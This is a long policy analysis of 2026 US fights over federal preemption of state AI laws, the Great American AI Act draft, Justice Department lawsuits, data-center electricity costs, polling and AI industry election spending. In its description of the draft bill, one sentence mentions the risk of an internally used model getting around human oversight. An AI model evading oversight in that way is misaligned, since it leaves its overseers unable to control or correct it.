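His reading has better support in Trump's executive order of December 2025. Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, and he did not limit this exception to laws that apply to everyone. The framework's drafters either narrowed his exception or thought the two phrases meant the same thing. The first explanation seems more likely, because the zoning clause protects rules aimed specifically at AI infrastructure, so the drafters evidently knew how to write a broad exception.

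California's law might survive even without the exception, since Congress would override it only if it imposed an undue burden or fell into one of the areas closed to states. Sending a reminder every three hours costs almost nothing, but a company that missed one reminder to each of 100,000 teenagers could owe $100 million in damages. Its lawyers could also argue that children have always been free to talk to imaginary friends, so the state is burdening a lawful activity because it involves AI. If Congress copied the White House's wording into a statute, the outcome would be uncertain.

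Blackburn's exception is much clearer. Nextgov reported that her draft would preempt state law except where a state "provides greater protection to minors" than the federal provisions do, so California could add to the federal protections. Judges would still find some laws hard to compare. A state that made companies check every user's identity might keep more children away from AI companions, but companies would also have to collect more data about children, and it is not obvious whether that is greater protection overall. Even so, California's law would probably pass Blackburn's test wherever it demanded more than Congress did, and companies would know which test applied.

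### A frontier model law and a zoning rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is much less likely to survive under the framework. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the act requires the biggest AI companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

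A safety framework describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is a central part of development. California could argue that it only requires companies to disclose their methods, not to build models in a particular way. But a company cannot publish a framework without having one, and the White House is unlikely to have written a ban on state regulation of development that spares the best-known example. The employee protections and the duty to report incidents after a model's release have a better chance of surviving because they are less directly about building models.

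The White House wants to take this power from the states because a model built in San Francisco can do damage in every state, and a dangerous one is a national security problem. That is a good argument for a federal law on frontier models, but the framework does not propose one. If Congress followed the framework exactly, California's disclosure rules would be overridden and no federal rules would replace them.

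Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, is a useful test of the zoning clause. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centers in certain areas. Developers now need the board's approval for each new project, after public hearings. The clause protects state authority over "the placement of AI infrastructure", so it allows rules that single out data centers. Counties get their zoning powers from the state, so a court would very probably apply the clause to them.

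The clause might not protect every condition a county attaches to its approval. A required distance from homes is clearly about placement. A limit on noise or water use is less clearly so, though it might survive as an ordinary local rule. If the county required a company to disclose which models it was training in the building, the county would be using its zoning power to regulate AI development, and the company would have a good case for challenging the requirement.

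### The argument about fifty sets of rules

Republican supporters of preemption mostly argue that companies cannot cope with different rules in every state. Attorney General Pam Bondi repeated Trump's version of this argument in a January memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" and the trouble they cause, especially for start-ups. Cammack made the point about start-ups at the summit. Cruz has compared AI with the early internet, which Congress mostly left alone in the 1990s. He stood beside Trump in the Oval Office when Trump signed the December order. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana also warns against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" through a patchwork of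 state laws.

The concern about small companies is reasonable. Suppose complying with one state's chatbot law costs $20,000 a year in legal advice and engineering. If all 50 states had different laws, a five-person company could pay up to $1 million a year. Google would pay roughly the same but could easily afford it. The real figure would usually be lower, because a company can often satisfy every state by building its product to the strictest state's standard. That fails only when rules contradict each other, for instance if one state requires companies to keep children's conversations and another requires that they be deleted.

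But the argument applies to some laws far better than others. California's heaviest duties for frontier developers fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not on the start-ups Cammack is concerned about. Small companies are more likely to run into state rules on how they use AI, such as those covering chatbots, hiring software or credit scoring. The White House is firmest about limiting state rules on AI development, where the patchwork hurts start-ups least. Its limits on state rules about use are all qualified by the word "undue" or "unduly".

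### The Republicans who object

Blackburn's objection has always been conditional. In 2025 she argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and Hawley took a similar position at the summit. Both senators are open to some limits on state authority over AI, and Blackburn's own draft would remove part of it.

Representative Chip Roy of Texas, one of the most conservative members of the House, called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The article also notes that activists on both the left and the right wanted far-reaching state rules.

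Republican governors have their own reasons to object, since they would lose power to regulate AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organized the 2025 letter in which 17 of them opposed the moratorium. Ron DeSantis of Florida has called stripping states of jurisdiction a subsidy to large technology companies. He fears that states could no longer deal with online censorship, predatory apps aimed at children, or data centers' demand for electricity and water. The framework partly addresses his concern about data centers by protecting zoning, but it does nothing about censorship by companies, because its free speech section restricts only the federal government.

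Kratsios replied to the objectors that preemption "has to be a give and take". He described the framework as "a tailored approach" that lets states act while giving companies and families a common set of rules. This directly answers Blackburn and Hawley, who had asked for a federal standard, and Hawley responded well to it. It offers little to Roy, because adding other provisions to the bill will not persuade someone who thinks Congress should not displace state law.

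States would give up specific powers in exchange for what are mostly goals whose details Congress would work out later. Congress could write weak child safety rules and a strong preemption clause and still claim to have followed the framework.

House Democrats made this complaint on the day the framework appeared. They introduced the GUARDRAILS Act (Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act) to keep states free to pass their own safeguards. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed a companion bill. Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the House sponsors, said that states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development, deployment, and use". Ted Lieu of California called Trump's attempt to make law by executive order "a sham".

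Beyer's position is close to the one Blackburn held in 2025. Both would let Congress replace state protections only once it had good ones of its own. They would disagree about what good protections are, since her draft includes audits for political bias, which his party would be unlikely to accept. Still, the strongest objection to the framework came from members of both parties, and a serious federal standard might win some of them over. Two House members tried to write one in June.

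### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They released it with two more Republicans, Houchin and Scott Franklin of Florida, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California.

The draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, a rule that eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* places in Section 121. Obernolte and Trahan define development, which the White House left undefined, as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it, and their laws of general applicability would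 remain in effect.

This mostly resolves the doubt about California's companion chatbot law. The law firm DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected. The draft does not preempt rules on deployed products, so it does not need an exception for child safety.

The draft would still override California's frontier law. A document from Trahan's office lists it with similar laws in New York and Illinois that the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's document is probably a better guide to the sponsors' intent than the Washington Examiner's report that the Illinois law would survive. Her office also expected the draft to preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of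 their training data, and part of another on watermarks.

Trahan's word is partly accurate, because the draft would replace these laws with similar federal duties. The duties would apply to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run nonstop for about 116 days to reach that threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers, which the state laws lack.

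Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and notify the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of critical safety incidents. CAISI, a Commerce Department office, tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The draft would establish it in law and provide it with $100 million a year. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, would have two further duties.

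The companies would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would have to explain the thresholds they use to judge that risk and how they protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would also have to cover risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

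Large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to audit them twice a year, and again whenever CAISI's director asked. The auditors would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its framework was adequate. They could refer violations to the US Attorney General or to state attorneys general, and would have to do so if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. CAISI would license the auditors. DLA Piper and the Washington Examiner report that the licenses would be federal, though Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the auditors as licensed by the states.

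The audits are the most important thing the draft adds to California's law, which relies on companies to describe their own safety practices accurately. Illinois legislators had just passed their own audit requirement. Under the federal version, however, each developer would hire its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy. The draft would also shield auditors from some liability. CAISI's control over licenses could keep them honest, but only if it had enough staff to notice bad audits. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

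Penalties would be much heavier than under the state laws. Zweifel-Keegan puts them at up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap a company's liability at between $1 million and $3 million. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $30 million. State attorneys general could also sue, but the Washington Examiner reports that the federal government could freeze a state's suit at any time by filing its own. A future administration friendly to the industry could use that power to take over a strong case and settle it for a small sum.

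The framework and audit duties would expire after three years, along with the bar on state laws. Unless Congress acted, states could then resume enforcing their old laws. This would give both sides a reason to negotiate again, although AI may change a lot before then.

Even with these duties, Zweifel-Keegan observes, the audits come after training and no federal agency could stop a company from releasing a model. He also thinks the focus on frontier models would have seemed out of place before that same week, when Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of the most powerful ones. In March the White House had wanted no new rulemaking body, and a center that licenses auditors comes rather close to one. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

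### Too narrow for some and too broad for others

The draft preempted too little for Republicans who worried mainly about the patchwork of state laws. A start-up with a companion app would still have to follow every state's chatbot law, and a company that sold hiring software would still face every state's rules on automated decisions. Cammack had asked for relief from this kind of problem. The draft would mostly relieve large developers, while subjecting them to new audits and higher fines. NetChoice complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

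The draft also omits several things that the White House or Republican senators wanted. It does not cover copyright, licensing, digital replicas or child safety, though Zweifel-Keegan attributes the omission of child safety to the separate package already moving through the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its only free speech provision orders a study of informal government pressure on AI platforms.

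Houchin defended the narrow approach, arguing that it set a national standard for building models while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". This is probably the best Republican case for the draft. The draft protects state child safety laws more reliably than the framework does, which ought to appeal to Hawley, and it supplies the federal substitute that was missing in 2025. It would not satisfy Roy, who made his "non-starter" remark the week after its release.

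The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, saying in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake". His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The heads of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft "a hard no".

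Carson argued that the draft would turn a floor on state AI laws into a ceiling. That is true of laws on development, since for three years no state could demand more than Congress did, but not of laws on chatbots or hiring software, which states could make as strict as they liked. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further and said the draft traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return", but the text on deployment and the new federal duties both seem to contradict this.

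The critics have a better point about where development ends, a problem that the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises. A state might forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot unless they have tested how it responds to talk of suicide. The ban applies when the company offers the product, so it looks like a rule on deployment. But the testing happens before release, and the draft counts anything a developer does before deployment as development. A company would argue that the law was preempted, the state would disagree, and the children the law was meant to protect would have to wait for a court to decide. Developers also keep training models after releasing them, so a model can be deployed and under development at once.

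Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and favored the audits, but opposed the preemption clause. He thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft meets that test fairly well on frontier safety, where its audits and fines exceed California's, but does badly on training data, where it would override a disclosure law without replacing it.

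State officials' later positions were closer to the draft than the early reaction suggested. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In November, the National Governors Association asked for federal rules on national risks while states protected consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). Both groups include Democrats, so they do not speak for Republicans alone. But the governors divided federal and state responsibilities roughly as Obernolte and Trahan had proposed. Many state officials seem willing to let the federal government regulate frontier models if it actually does so, but much less willing to give up laws on the products their residents use.

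### What the Justice Department has won in court

While Congress argued, the administration was also challenging state laws in court. Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, as Trump had ordered. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that creating the task force changed nothing by itself, since the government still had to win in court. The Justice Department set up a separate group in November to coordinate its enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

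The Justice Department's first target was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that Trump had singled out in his order. The law covered AI that businesses use for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would push them to treat people differently by race or sex. It also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

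No judge ruled on this argument that spring. Colorado's legislators were already considering a replacement, so the state, xAI and the department jointly asked the court to pause the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The court agreed on 27 April, and HR Dive (2026) reported that the order also paused enforcement. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

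The administration can claim some credit for Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law, but it is hard to tell how much. Businesses had attacked the law from the start, and the state had delayed it before the federal government got involved. Many legislators already wanted to change the law, and the lawsuit gave them another reason. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal in July still criticized the original law, which no longer existed by then.

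The department's other intervention, in Minnesota, is a better test of the framework's clause on third parties. In May the state banned "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a realistic fake nude. The law makes whoever controls the website or software responsible if a user creates such an image, with penalties of up to $500,000. According to xAI's complaint, as described in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the company is responsible even if it didn't know about the image or intend it.

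This is almost exactly what the White House wants to prevent: a state punishing a developer for what somebody else did with its model. But the clause covers only a third party's "unlawful" conduct, and a user who makes a fake nude without sharing it may not be committing a crime. The company would then have to rely on the clause about lawful uses and claim that Minnesota was unduly burdening those uses. Few Republicans would want to make that claim in public. Every member of the state Senate and all but one in the House voted for the ban, so almost every Republican in the legislature supported a law that the framework would probably override.

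xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest. Constantin reports that the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but did not ask the judge to block the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September. He found that xAI had waited too long to ask for emergency relief and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). He also concluded "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported.

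On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis, put Minnesota's ban on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. This is the most concrete setback for a state AI law in either case, but xAI won it on a request that the Justice Department had not formally supported, and the judges might still uphold the ban. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues noted in the spring, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, that xAI had failed to get an injunction against California's law on training data in a separate case and had appealed.

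By late 2026, the department had helped pause one law that the state was about to rewrite and had supported a company that won a temporary halt to another. No reported decision had adopted its equal protection argument or struck down a state AI law at its request. The campaign may have discouraged some legislators, but it did not stop them from passing AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found in June that states had backed away from broad laws on AI bias, partly because their governors considered them too hard on the industry. States were instead passing narrower laws on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and preventing catastrophes.

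## What do Republicans think AI means for voters?

Almost every Republican in Congress accepts that households should not have to pay for the power that data centers use. No House Republican voted against a bill on this in September 2026. Republicans disagree about how binding the law should be. The administration relies mainly on a voluntary promise by technology companies. House Republicans and Senator Jon Husted tried to turn part of that promise into a federal standard that states could decline to adopt, while Hawley wants firm guarantees. Republicans have proposed much less on jobs, another of voters' main worries about AI.

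When Axios pressed Kratsios at the summit on jobs, child safety and daily life, he kept citing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Only one of the pledge's five commitments concerns jobs, and none concerns children. Even on electricity, the pledge depends heavily on people outside the federal government.

### How a data center can raise household bills

Data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026) cites a study by the Department of Energy and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which projects that they will use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. Growth on that scale can affect household bills in two main ways.

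One is the cost of wires and substations, which a utility normally recovers from its customers over many years. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on upgrades for a new data center and spreads the cost over 20 years and one million households. Each household would pay $25 a year before financing, or about $47 if lenders and investors require a 7% annual return. Households would pay nothing for the upgrades if the data center's tariff, the prices and terms that regulators approve for it, covers the whole cost.

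That protection fails if the data center closes early. After five years the company would have paid $125 million of the $500 million, and the utility would seek the remaining $375 million from its other customers, unless the contract required the company to keep paying. This risk is not new. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer Protection Reality*, much of the country suffered after utilities planned for a surge in demand that never came in the 1980s.

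The other way is through the price of electricity itself. When demand grows faster than supply, more expensive power plants have to run, and everyone who buys from the same market pays more. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays an extra $50 for every half-cent increase in the price per kilowatt-hour. Charging the data center for its wires does not prevent this, because someone still has to add new supply.

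Data centers can also lower bills. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, so a large new customer that pays more than it costs to serve leaves less for other customers to cover. However, Jones cites research from an MIT energy center which found that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised residential prices by 2.1%, or about $3 on a monthly bill of $150.

This is small compared with the anger over data centers, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* attributes rising bills to several compounding factors. But an average can hide large increases in a few places, and most of those 15 years came before the AI boom. The estimate is reasonable evidence that data centers were not the main cause of past increases, but it is a poor guide to bills in 2030.

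### What the companies promised

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were the original signatories, according to the fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They signed on 4 March, about two weeks before the framework came out. The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

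- **Supply.** Build, bring or buy enough new generation to meet the data centers' demand, and pay its full cost.
- **Delivery.** Pay for all the new power lines and other upgrades the data centers require.
- **Payment.** Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not the company uses the power.
- **Jobs.** Hire from the local community and set up training programs.
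- **Reliability.** Coordinate with grid operators and, when possible, share backup generators during shortages.

The promises are well chosen, since the one on supply addresses the price of electricity, the one on delivery addresses the cost of wires, and the one on payment addresses the risk that a data center closes early. But the text includes no penalty, deadline or inspector, and companies only agree to "voluntarily negotiate" the separate rates, so a company that negotiated without reaching an agreement could argue that it had kept its word. Trump's accompanying statement, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), nevertheless describes the companies as offering a "guarantee" that household costs will not rise. Sacks made much the same claim in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

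Most of the officials who could make the pledge binding work for the states. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, while state commissions set most retail rates. The commissioners' national association, NARUC (2026), thanked Trump the day after the signing for recognizing that states are responsible for the rate designs and contract terms that prevent costs from shifting. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also observes in *State utility laws are the primary barrier* that state politicians have more influence over rates than federal politicians do. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies warned that the split between state and federal authority could hamper the pledge, according to RTO Insider's *Questions Raised over Ratepayer Protection Pledge*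 (2026).

Even a willing commission would face difficult decisions. According to an article in Utility Dive, charging companies for every delivery upgrade is fair but "not straightforward" to do. If a new transmission line served a data center and also made blackouts less likely in a nearby town, regulators would have to decide how much of the line the data center "required".

The White House later recruited utilities, electric cooperatives, developers and governors to its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. According to the current version, more than 300 organizations have joined, together covering about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. The pledge presents this coverage as an answer to skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, who had pointed out that state regulators, buyers and sellers set power prices.

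That is a partial answer, because governors appoint utility commissioners in most states but cannot set rates themselves. The utilities' signatures are more useful, because a utility can propose a separate tariff for data centers, which becomes binding once the commission approves it. The pledge could therefore put political pressure on states to adopt enforceable rules. States had already begun to adopt such tariffs, so it would be hard to tell how much the pledge contributed.

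### Building faster

In the framework, the White House asks Congress to ensure that residential customers "do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new AI data centers. Taken literally, this request is stronger than anything Republican leaders later brought to a vote. It covers only households, so a business such as a bakery could still pay more.

The White House also wants faster federal permits, so that developers can build or buy on-site and "behind-the-meter" power. Behind-the-meter power reaches a data center without passing through the utility's meter, for instance from gas turbines next to the building. The two requests fit together fairly well, because a data center with its own plant needs less from the grid and competes less for existing supply. But its neighbors would have to live beside a power plant as well as a data center, and many objections to data centers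 are about noise and land.

Faster federal permits would also not affect local ones, since the framework would leave zoning to the states. Republicans who want rapid construction therefore need the consent of the communities involved. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado argued on the House floor that the country must build data centers to compete with China, but not "on the back of Americans" struggling with electric bills. It was already doubtful that locals would choose data centers when Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, praised their benefits and added, "Let locals make the choice, and let consumers reap the benefits."

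### The Ratepayer Protection Act

House Republicans spent weeks debating how to respond to the backlash. Members in close races pressed their leaders for a vote on Evans's Ratepayer Protection Act (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Guthrie also pushed for it privately. Trump had been criticizing AI regulation of any kind, so Guthrie argued that this bill matched the White House's aims.

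Evans wrote the bill with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) describes them as two of their parties' most vulnerable incumbents. The Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centers, which led the steel industry to drop its objections, and then approved it 52–0. Davidson's *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) reports that the data center industry, now the only target, opposed the late changes. The House passed the bill 417–3 on 16 September, and all three votes against it came from Democrats.

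The bill contains a federal standard under which large data centers would pay the full cost of the generation and grid upgrades they require, but states would only have to consider it. They would have one year to begin and two years to finish, and could then reject the standard. This approach comes from the law the bill would amend, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which Congress used to make state regulators consider ways of saving energy. The Supreme Court upheld that kind of requirement in 1982. It has since ruled that Congress cannot order states to enact a federal program, so a mandatory version would have to impose the duty on companies directly.

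Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, had introduced a bill over the summer that would do this. On 17 September he blocked Husted's attempt to pass the House bill without a recorded vote. On 30 September Senate Republicans tried again but lost a procedural vote, with 57 of the 60 votes they needed, including four from Democrats. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", while Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans a win, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

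Both accusations have some merit. Electricity costs were central to Husted's reelection campaign in Ohio, and *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Punchbowl News as saying that Democrats could either look bad for blocking a bill that nearly all House Democrats had supported or give him a victory. But the Democrats were right that the bill was weak. Travis Fisher, who studies energy at the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed with its goal but compared both the bill and the pledge to "thoughts and prayers" (Cato Institute, *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, thought the bill would usefully express support for the states but have limited direct effect. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" a shift that states had begun, according to *House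 passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

Husted told the Senate that the bill was the only available path that "will lower electricity prices". At best, the bill would have prevented some future increases.

Republican leaders defer to the states on electricity but not on AI laws. They wanted each state to decide whether technology companies must pay for the electricity costs they cause, while the White House wants to stop states from making their own decisions about AI development. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since a substation serves one region and a model can be used anywhere. But both positions also spare technology companies a binding rule, which is roughly Hawley's complaint.

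### Jobs

The White House's requests on jobs are milder still, and none would require employers to do anything. In Part VI of the framework, it asks Congress to use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education and workforce programs, including apprenticeships. It also wants land-grant universities to offer technical assistance and AI programs for young people.

The White House also asks for more federal research on "task-level workforce realignment". A paralegal, for example, searches documents, drafts letters and talks to clients. AI might do most of the searching and drafting but little of the talking. Studying tasks could show which jobs are likely to shrink before the losses appear in unemployment figures, but it would not help people who have already lost their jobs.

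Hawley and Blackburn want companies to disclose more about AI-related layoffs. In November 2025 Hawley and Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report these layoffs to the Labor Department, and Blackburn's draft also calls for quarterly reports. The reports would give Congress better evidence than it has now at a fairly low cost, though they would not save any jobs, and employers would have some freedom to decide which layoffs to blame on AI.

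Supporters of rapid construction emphasize the jobs it creates. Powell McCormick of Meta told the summit that the country would need 500,000 electricians within two years to build AI infrastructure. Meta has an interest in that estimate because it wants the data centers built. Even if the estimate is right, many of the jobs would end when construction does, and an office worker who loses a job to AI cannot quickly become an electrician.

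Warner was far more pessimistic. He put unemployment among recent college graduates at 9% and offered to bet anyone in the room that it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028, according to Axios. For comparison, unemployment in the whole US workforce peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression. Warner cited no model or study for his forecast in the published remarks, so it probably mainly shows how alarmed he is.

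Warner still opposed halting construction. He called a moratorium on new data centers proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York "idiocy", Axios reported. Hawley, a Republican, had been more sympathetic to the concerns behind the proposal and sounded closer to Sanders on data centers than Warner did. On layoffs, Hawley sounded closer to Warner than to the Republican White House. Democrats were also divided over the Ratepayer Protection Act. All but three of the House Democrats who voted supported it, but most Senate Democrats blocked it.

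### What polls found

Republican voters are less opposed to data centers than Democrats, but many dislike them. The University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 people in late August 2026 and found that 65% would oppose an AI data center in their local community. Roll Call reports that this included 52% of Republicans, 71% of independents and 76% of Democrats. The university conducted the poll itself, so it is more trustworthy than one from a company or campaign group with an interest in the answer.

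The Republican figure is less certain than the overall one. If about 300 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for that group was nearly six percentage points, too large to tell whether a majority opposed a local data center. The poll does show that Republican voters were deeply divided over something their party's leaders were promoting.

A question about data centers in one's own community also measures something narrower than opposition to AI, because a voter might want the United States to build them quickly but not want one nearby. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University on a broader policy, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

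Trump won about 55% of the vote in Ohio in 2024. If the people in the Bowling Green poll voted as the state did, and all of the other 45% favored the ban, the remaining 26 points of support must have come from nearly half of Trump's voters. The true share was probably higher, since it is unlikely that everyone else favored the ban. A pause on construction therefore had substantial Republican support in at least one state.

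Neither poll asked about preemption, and support for it is hard to infer from them. Someone who opposes a data center because of noise may have no opinion about who should regulate chatbots. Anthropic's claim at the summit that over 70% of Americans want the government to play a role in AI does not help much either. The figure came from the company's own research and was not broken down by party. Cammack and Roy could also both cite it, because "the government" could mean Congress or a state legislature.

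### The local votes of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia, counts 27 approved measures that limited or opposed data centers and 13 rejected measures that favored them. CNBC's description of all 41 as proposals to restrict construction is therefore not quite right.

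The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Some Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Perry, Ohio, required developers seeking certain tax incentives to provide guarantees to the community. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers.

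Voters in Republican areas also opposed data centers. Of the 41 measures, 28 were in states that Trump carried in 2024, including 21 in Ohio. Voters sided against data centers on all but the one in Harwood. In Adams County, a heavily Republican part of rural Ohio, voters approved two measures that introduced zoning in unincorporated areas, accepting new limits on what landowners can build.

These results are stronger evidence than a poll because people were deciding what could happen where they live. But the communities were not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project or residents have organized against one. So 40 out of 41 probably overstates how often other towns would vote the same way. The results also do not show that voters would reject every data center regardless of the terms. The Perry measure suggests that some would negotiate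 if they could get enforceable guarantees, which is closer to Hawley's position than to the pledge.

Husted lost his Senate seat on the same day to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made data centers central to his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had sponsored the Senate version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which may have helped him a little, but Brown could point to Husted's earlier support for data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor.

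### Money from the AI industry

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

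Most of that money went to primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic candidate, Alex Bores, who helped write New York's law on frontier models. Public First supported Bores and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

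By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular the industry was. The groups may also have avoided close races because they wanted influence, and a candidate in a safe seat is almost certain to be in Congress when it writes an AI law.

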